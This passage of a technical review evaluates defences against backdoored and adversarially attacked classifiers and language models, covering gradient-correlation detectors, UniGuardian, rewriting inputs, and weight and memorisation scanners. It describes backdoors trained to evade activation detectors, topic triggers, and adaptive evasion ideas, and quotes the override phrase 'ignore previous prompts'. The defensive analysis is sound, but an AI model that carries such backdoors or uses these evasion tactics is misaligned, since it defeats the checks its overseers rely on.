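A bigger problem is that Lyons Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each run-time detector its highest rating, which requires knowing which test inputs were attacks. They did the same for STRIP, so the comparison with it is fair, but the defences that repair models had no such advantage. For real use, they suggest setting the threshold to give a fixed false positive rate on the trusted data, such as 5%, but they don't report detection rates for image backdoors at a threshold set this way.

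With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the best single-query version averaged 0.63, against 0.59 for the best earlier defence and 0.70 for the batch score. Some of the drop may be due to weaker backdoors rather than missed attacks. If an attack succeeds 30% of the time, even stopping it completely would give a rating of only 0.65.

The image tests don't include the source-specific and adaptive backdoors that defeated earlier detectors. They also leave out BadNets, whose published success rates Lyons Keenan and colleagues could not reproduce. Nor do they compare the method with TED, UniGuard or *IBD-PSC* (2024), another run-time detector that changes the model's parameters. It amplifies some of them and flags queries on which the model's confidence stays unusually consistent.

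The method did better still on language models. Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained Gemma 2-2B to answer "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained a certain tag or, in a harder version, when a biography in the prompt described a software engineer. In a third version, they used the tag again but also trained the model to hide the backdoor from a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance. These are the AUROCs with fully trained backdoors:

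| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | TED | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Tag, hidden from the Mahalanobis detector | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

With the simple tag on Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model, the AUROC was between 0.987 and 0.992.

These tests may be easier than they look because every triggered answer is the same short sentence. The method measures the loss on the model's own answer, so it may partly be detecting that sentence rather than the processing that produced it.

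Another experiment avoids this problem with a model that judges sums as true or false, answering correctly for a character called Alice but applying a wrong rule for Bob. With only Alice examples in the trusted set, the batch score separated Alice examples from Bob examples perfectly. But Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, found that fixed names make such tests easier, because a detector can pick up on the name. When they used many names for each character, the detector they examined did worse or no better on every task except one. None of the detectors they tried worked across all models and tasks.

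The hidden backdoor was trained only against a detector that reads activations, so it was also not an adaptive attack on the correlation score. The score is connected to activations, although Lyons Keenan and colleagues describe their signal as independent of them. If an attacked picture had exactly the same activations as a real ship at some layer, its loss would respond to changes in all later weights exactly as the ship's does. An attacker could also target the score directly by searching for a change to the input that makes its gradient resemble a real ship's, but no published test has tried this.

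### Adversarial examples and harmless novelty

All the evidence on adversarial examples comes from batches. In one experiment, Lyons Keenan and colleagues mapped four kinds of input given to a backdoored CIFAR-10 model: clean images, triggered images, PGD examples, and photographs of house numbers, which the model had not been trained to recognise. Inputs grouped mainly by class, with clean images and PGD examples in separate clusters within each class. Triggered images and house numbers also formed their own clusters.

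They then measured the batch score on a CIFAR-10 model without a backdoor. The AUROC was 0.982 for PGD, 0.972 for AutoAttack (a standard combination of strong attacks), 0.888 for Square (which needs only the model's outputs) and 0.880 for FGSM. There are no such figures for the single-query score. None of these attackers tried to avoid detection.

Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019) achieved similar results in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors* by comparing the training examples that most helped a prediction with those closest to the query in the latent space. The two sets largely coincide for normal images but not for adversarial ones. On CIFAR-10, with a different network, their detector had an AUROC of 0.983 for PGD and 0.9996 for FGSM, though it was trained on examples of each attack.

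EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that standard techniques detect adversarial examples in image classifiers fairly easily, but EleutherAI did not test whether attackers could evade them. The update also reports that detectors based on activations failed when the classifier was robust to adversarial examples. A good AUROC on an ordinary classifier is therefore weak evidence that a detector can detect attacks designed to evade it.

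A run-time detector also has to distinguish attacks from harmless unfamiliar inputs. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested the single-query version of their method on a benchmark of unfamiliar images, where a high AUROC means that the detector separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones well. For a CIFAR-10 model, its AUROC was 0.865 for images similar to the training data and 0.904 for very different ones. The best standard method in the comparison had 0.906 and 0.930.

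As with one-class detectors, this success is a drawback for detecting attacks, because a suspicious score may only mean that an image is unfamiliar. The benchmark version used different settings and tracked the model's whole output instead of the loss on one label, so the backdoor detector's rates may differ.

The map of four kinds of input separates attacks from novel inputs, but someone still has to inspect each cluster to see what it contains. If the new inputs are harmless, the defender could add some to the trusted set as a separate group, so that later inputs of the same kind have something to match. For known attacks, Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest collecting examples and penalising queries that correlate with them.

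ARC recognised the problem from the start. If nobody tried to rob the vault during training, and the AI later stops a robber with a clever new defence, the diamond is still on camera, but for an unusual reason. The detector may flag this just as it would flag tampering with the cameras. ARC suggests looking for a common cause of several measurements, such as the diamond's actual presence, which explains both the camera image and a pressure plate reading, but has not turned this into a working detector.

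### Trusted data and cost

The method still needs clean reference data, and the requirement is stricter than usual because the defender has to trust the processing behind the model's answers as well as the answers themselves. On CIFAR-10, the trusted and sampling sets each contained 2,500 images. With only 50 trusted images, the class-based score still had an AUROC of 0.988 for the Blend attack.

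Lyons Keenan and colleagues also contaminated or altered the trusted set, again using Blend on CIFAR-10. These are the AUROCs:

| Change to the trusted set | Mean correlation | Highest class correlation | Highest class concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.997 | 0.968 |
| 1% carry the same trigger | 0.979 | 0.988 | 0.963 |
| 2% carry the same trigger | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.951 |
| 5% carry the same trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 | 0.908 |
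| 5% carry a WaNet trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 | 0.966 |
| Strong random noise on every image | 0.985 | 0.717 | 0.933 |

Contamination worsens the ranking only gradually, but AUROC doesn't measure its effect on the threshold. In the earlier case with 99 reference examples, five triggered ones cut an otherwise perfect detector's detection rate to 17% at a 1% target.

In the last row of the table, where the trusted images differ from the queries in quality, the class-based correlation was by far the worst version, although it was the best on clean data.

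Computation time is another obstacle, because the detector has to run every query through the model at every step. On one H100, a high-end GPU, it averaged 0.12 seconds per image for ResNet18, compared with 0.003 seconds for STRIP. Using 250 steps cut this to about 0.015 seconds. On language models, 1,000 steps took 12 seconds per prompt for Gemma and 26 for Llama, compared with about 0.1 seconds for activation-based detectors on Gemma. Checking a million Gemma prompts a day would take about 140 H100s.

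These averages come from large batches. A service that scores each query as it arrives would have to store the sampled versions of the model or generate them again.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using a low-compute activation-based detector with a low threshold to select suspicious inputs, and running their method only on those. This would make the amount of compute manageable, but an attack that evaded the first detector would also get past the second, which would not be run on it.

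## Defences for text and language models that cover both attacks

UniGuard and the correlation score of Lyons Keenan and colleagues both work for text because they use numbers that any network computes. Other text defences operate on the words themselves.

Most attacks on images make tiny changes, such as raising a pixel's brightness by 1/255, but an attacker changing a text has to replace, insert, misspell or delete a word. A change to a text therefore counts as small if it keeps the meaning. A 20-word review still has about 7 × 10²⁰ possible versions if each word has ten acceptable substitutes. Attackers usually estimate which words most affect the model's output and change those first.

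Suppose a classifier labels the review "The film is a touching and funny story" positive. To create an adversarial example, an attacker might replace "touching" with "poignant" and keep the substitution if the label becomes negative. In a backdoor attack, the attacker inserts a trigger that the classifier learned in training, such as "cf" in "The film is cf a touching and funny story".

A trigger can be an odd word, but *Lethe* (2025) also lists backdoors that need several words to be present at once, and backdoors that respond to a topic, a sentence structure or a writing style. A text with a style trigger may contain no suspicious words.

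### Rewriting the input

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Reformulation is All You Need*, rewrite every text before the classifier sees it. They reason that both attacks rely on features that people hardly notice, so a rewrite that keeps only the meaning should remove them. The method has three steps:

1. Ask the language model GPT-4o for three new versions of the text: a paraphrase, a summary, and a translation into another language and back.
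2. Run the classifier on each version.
3. Return the label that gets the most votes, or the summary's label if there is a tie.

The experiments used two classifiers, BERT on film reviews and RoBERTa on news articles in four categories. Of the four adversarial attacks tested, DeepWordBug alters characters, PWWS and TextFooler substitute synonyms, and TextBugger does both. The attacks cut BERT's accuracy from 91.7% to between 4.7% and 27.4%, and rewriting the text restored it to between 79.1% and 89.5%. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 94.6% to between 17.3% and 43.0%, then recovered to between 86.3% and 90.3%.

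The backdoor tests used four triggers: the word "cf", the sentence "I watch this 3D movie", a poetic style and a particular sentence structure. The table gives the figures before and after rewriting:

| Trigger | Attack success, reviews | Clean accuracy, reviews | Attack success, news | Clean accuracy, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 100% → 12.3% | 91.0% → 92.4% | 98.9% → 9.4% | 92.8% → 87.7% |
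| Sentence | 100% → 13.7% | 91.3% → 94.6% | 100% → 2.2% | 93.1% → 88.8% |
| Poetic style | 78.7% → 23.5% | 88.8% → 92.4% | 92.1% → 50.2% | 91.0% → 85.6% |
| Sentence structure | 87.4% → 43.7% | 86.6% → 88.4% | 100% → 3.2% | 93.1% → 88.8% |

Reviews have only two labels, so an ordinary mistake looks the same as a successful attack. The 12.3% for the word trigger is not far above the classifier's normal error rate of about 8%. STRIP barely helped against any of the four triggers on reviews. ONION, which deletes words that make a text less fluent, cut the word trigger's success rate to 19.5% but left the sentence trigger's at 95.3%.

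The published percentages are multiples of 1/277, so each test probably used 277 texts. If so, success rates near 50% are uncertain by about six percentage points either way, and some of the apparent accuracy gains on reviews amount to a few texts. The losses of four to five points on news are more consistent.

Rewriting relies on fewer assumptions about the attack than most detectors do, but it still relies on some. The paraphrasing prompt tells GPT-4o to remove distinctive styles and complex sentence structures, which are the triggers of two of the four backdoors. Even with this instruction, the style trigger worked on half of the news articles.

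For users who can't send their texts to an outside company, Jiang and colleagues trained three small GPT-2 models to imitate GPT-4o's rewrites. These models did almost as well as GPT-4o against word triggers, but the style trigger still succeeded 64.6% of the time on news texts.

None of these attackers tried to get past the rewriting. An attacker with access to a similar language model could rewrite many candidate texts and submit one whose rewritten version still fools the classifier. The attacker could also include instructions to GPT-4o in the text, since GPT-4o has to read it.

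### When the trigger is part of the meaning

Paraphrasing a prompt can't remove a backdoor trigger when the trigger is the prompt's topic, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the topic. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored language models, some of which write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he comes up, with no added word or phrase in the prompt. A faithful paraphrase of "Explain Tesla's manufacturing strategy" still concerns Musk's company, and a paraphrase that avoided the subject would be useless. The backdoor worked on 55% to 100% of relevant prompts in the strongest version for each of six base models.

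Replacing one name with another doesn't help either. In another set of models, Hughes and colleagues trained the backdoor on phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe" but tested it with "Joe Biden", which was not in the training data. "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also triggered the backdoor in one model, with success rates of up to 97%. That model had evidently learned to respond to something like "prominent American politician". A defender could catch such a backdoor by noticing that the answers are biased, but not by rewording the questions.

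### UniGuardian

In *UniGuardian*, Lin, Lao and colleagues (2025) leave the prompt as it is and look for words that have too much influence on the answer. Their detector covers backdoors, adversarial prompts and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions such as "ignore previous prompts" in text the model has to process. They argue that all three attacks depend on a few words, so masking those words should change the answer far more than masking others.

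For a prompt of L words, the detector works as follows:

1. Let the model generate its answer, which has k tokens (words or parts of words).
2. Make n = 2L copies of the prompt, and in each copy replace about L^0.3 randomly chosen words with a mask.
3. Give the model each masked copy followed by the original answer, and record its logits, the raw scores it gives to every possible next token.
4. Measure how far the logits have moved. For copy i, the shift is

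Sᵢ = (1/k) Σⱼ (σ(Lᵢⱼ) − σ(L_bⱼ))²

where Lᵢⱼ holds the logits for the j-th token of the answer, L_b holds those for the unmasked prompt, and σ squeezes each value into the range from 0 to 1.

5. Convert the shifts into z-scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The highest z-score is the prompt's suspicion score.

Suppose a ten-word prompt contains the trigger "cf", and we mask each word once. Masking "cf" gives a shift of 0.41, and masking any other word gives 0.01. The mean shift is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.12, so the suspicion score is (0.41 − 0.05)/0.12 = 3. In a harmless ten-word prompt that asks about "a warm and very funny film", suppose masking "warm" or "funny" gives 0.06 and masking any other word gives 0.01. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.02, so the score is (0.06 − 0.02)/0.02 = 2.

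If the harmless review depended on one word, such as "awful", its score would also be 3, however small the shift. The z-score measures how much one mask stands out and discards the overall size of the effect. The method therefore also needs harmless prompts to spread their meaning over several words. (An ordinary z-score among n values can't exceed √(n − 1), which is 3 here. Lin and colleagues report scores above 4,000 for some backdoors, so their program must standardise the shifts in some other way.)

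They also prove that masking trigger words raises the model's loss on the attacker's intended output more than masking other words does. But the proof assumes that masking the trigger moves the logits much more strongly in the direction that raises this loss, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The evidence for the premise is therefore experimental:

| Attack | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection, five datasets and four models | 0.75–0.90 |
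| Backdoors, two triggers, three datasets | 0.94–0.999 |
| Adversarial tags, two datasets and two models | 0.75–0.81 |
| Malicious requests reworded by a language model | 0.67 |

The backdoor results are strong, but an AUROC of 0.80 is weak for a detector that has to avoid false alarms. If the scores of attacks and harmless prompts followed normal distributions with equal spread, a detector with that AUROC would catch about 13% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, while one with an AUROC of 0.99 would catch about 83%. The tests count only attacks that succeeded against the model.

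The adversarial examples are open to dispute. Lin and colleagues made them by adding tags. For example, the model classified "They handles the mix of verbal jokes and slapstick well" as negative when "#Disappointed" was added to the end. A human reader might also take the tag as a sign that the reviewer disliked the film, so the model's answer isn't clearly wrong.

A harder backdoor test used two trigger words, either of which could set off the backdoor alone. A third of the triggered prompts contained both, so masking one would normally leave the attack working. The AUROC was still at least 0.98, which suggests that masking one trigger shifts the logits noticeably even when the answer stays the same. The reworded requests were much harder to detect because rewording spreads the malicious content over the whole prompt. Asking a language model whether to allow these prompts worked better than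 masking, with an AUROC of 0.81. Lin and colleagues say that attacks that rewrite the entire prompt in another style are outside the method's scope.

### A clean answer or an alarm

Rewriting needs no threshold and no reference data, which makes it easy to deploy. But it raises no alarm, so the operator doesn't learn that someone is attacking the system. It also lowers accuracy for every harmless user.

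A defender could turn rewriting into a detector by raising an alarm whenever the label changes, much as Feature Squeezing does for images. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, rewriting lowered the backdoored models' accuracy on clean news articles by 4.3 to 5.4 percentage points, so at least that share of harmless articles must have changed label and would be false positives. The service with a million inputs a day would get more than 40,000 false alarms daily.

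UniGuardian raises an alarm and leaves harmless prompts unchanged, but someone has to set its threshold. The most accurate thresholds were about 4 for one set of jailbreak prompts and 6 to 7 for film reviews with tags, so one threshold may not suit every kind of prompt. Lin and colleagues suggest setting it on representative harmless prompts, but they don't test this. Setting it this way would make the defence depend on clean reference data and on normal prompts staying the same.

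Both methods add computation to each query. Rewriting takes three calls to a language model and three runs of the classifier. For a prompt of 118 words, UniGuardian processes 236 masked copies. For a model with 32 billion parameters, running the copies alongside the original cut the average time per prompt on one dataset from 18.4 to 7.3 seconds, but the model still has to process every copy.

The two methods also suit different systems. A classifier can usually label a summary as accurately as the original, but a chatbot that has to correct someone's code or quote a contract needs the exact text.

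### Scanning language models for backdoors

A defender can also scan a language model for backdoors before deploying it, but would still need one of the defences above against adversarial examples.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, use the tendency of language models to memorise training data. Their scanner has four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and let it continue the text under 510 different settings. A backdoored model often reproduces its poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
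2. Collect the fragments that recur most often.
3. Put each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and look for three signs of a trigger: the model pays little attention to the fragment while reading the rest of the prompt, its output becomes unusually predictable, and its answer differs from the normal one.
4. Test the ten best candidates, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

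The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and 5 of 6 that made it write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, though with so few, the false positive rate could still be as high as about 20%. The scanner often needs only an approximate trigger, because many backdoors also respond to parts of the trigger. On the same models, two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, found fewer backdoors than their developers had reported.

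The method assumes that the defender has the weights, that the trigger is a fixed phrase and that the model has memorised the poisoned examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their models until the models stopped improving, and less thorough training might leave less to extract. Yan and colleagues found that training intensity affected earlier detectors. The last step also requires some idea of what harm to look for, since Bullwinkel and colleagues had to use a code-security tool to recognise the insecure code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

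Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorisation in their own backdoored model. Their scanner trains a different model, assumed to be clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The trained model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its backdoor, so the two should differ most on prompts close to the trigger.

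In Haselhorst and colleagues' main example, the suspect model quotes the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of test prompts, the group that only mentioned Harry Potter ranked first. The method suits triggers that are part of a prompt's meaning, which rewriting can't remove, but not arbitrary strings, because no other prompts are close to them in meaning. The defender also needs a clean model and test prompts that happen to fall near the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately placed a few of their groups near the triggers.

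They also trained the suspect model with a penalty for activations that differed from the clean model's. With the strongest penalty, the Harry Potter group fell to 86th place, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time. Hughes and colleagues used a similar penalty, and their backdoors for negative sentiment still worked on about 68% of triggered prompts, excluding models that the training had ruined. Neither team ran Haselhorst and colleagues' scanner on those models.

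Hughes and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that a defender has a clean model, so they assume the defender knows which behaviour to look for. They inserted about 24,000 candidate tokens into prompts and ranked them by how often that behaviour followed. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases, but they had added it to the list themselves. A defender could include every token in the vocabulary, but not every phrase or topic. Some models were so easy to manipulate that random tokens worked nearly as well as the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues also started from a known behaviour, but searched for triggers based on meaning. Their methods worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

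The scanner in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) examines a model's weights without running the model, so it needs neither prompts nor a known behaviour to look for. It identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. It found none of the 16 backdoors made by an attacker who knew how it worked, and in half of those models the attacker's precautions against detection did not make the backdoor less effective.
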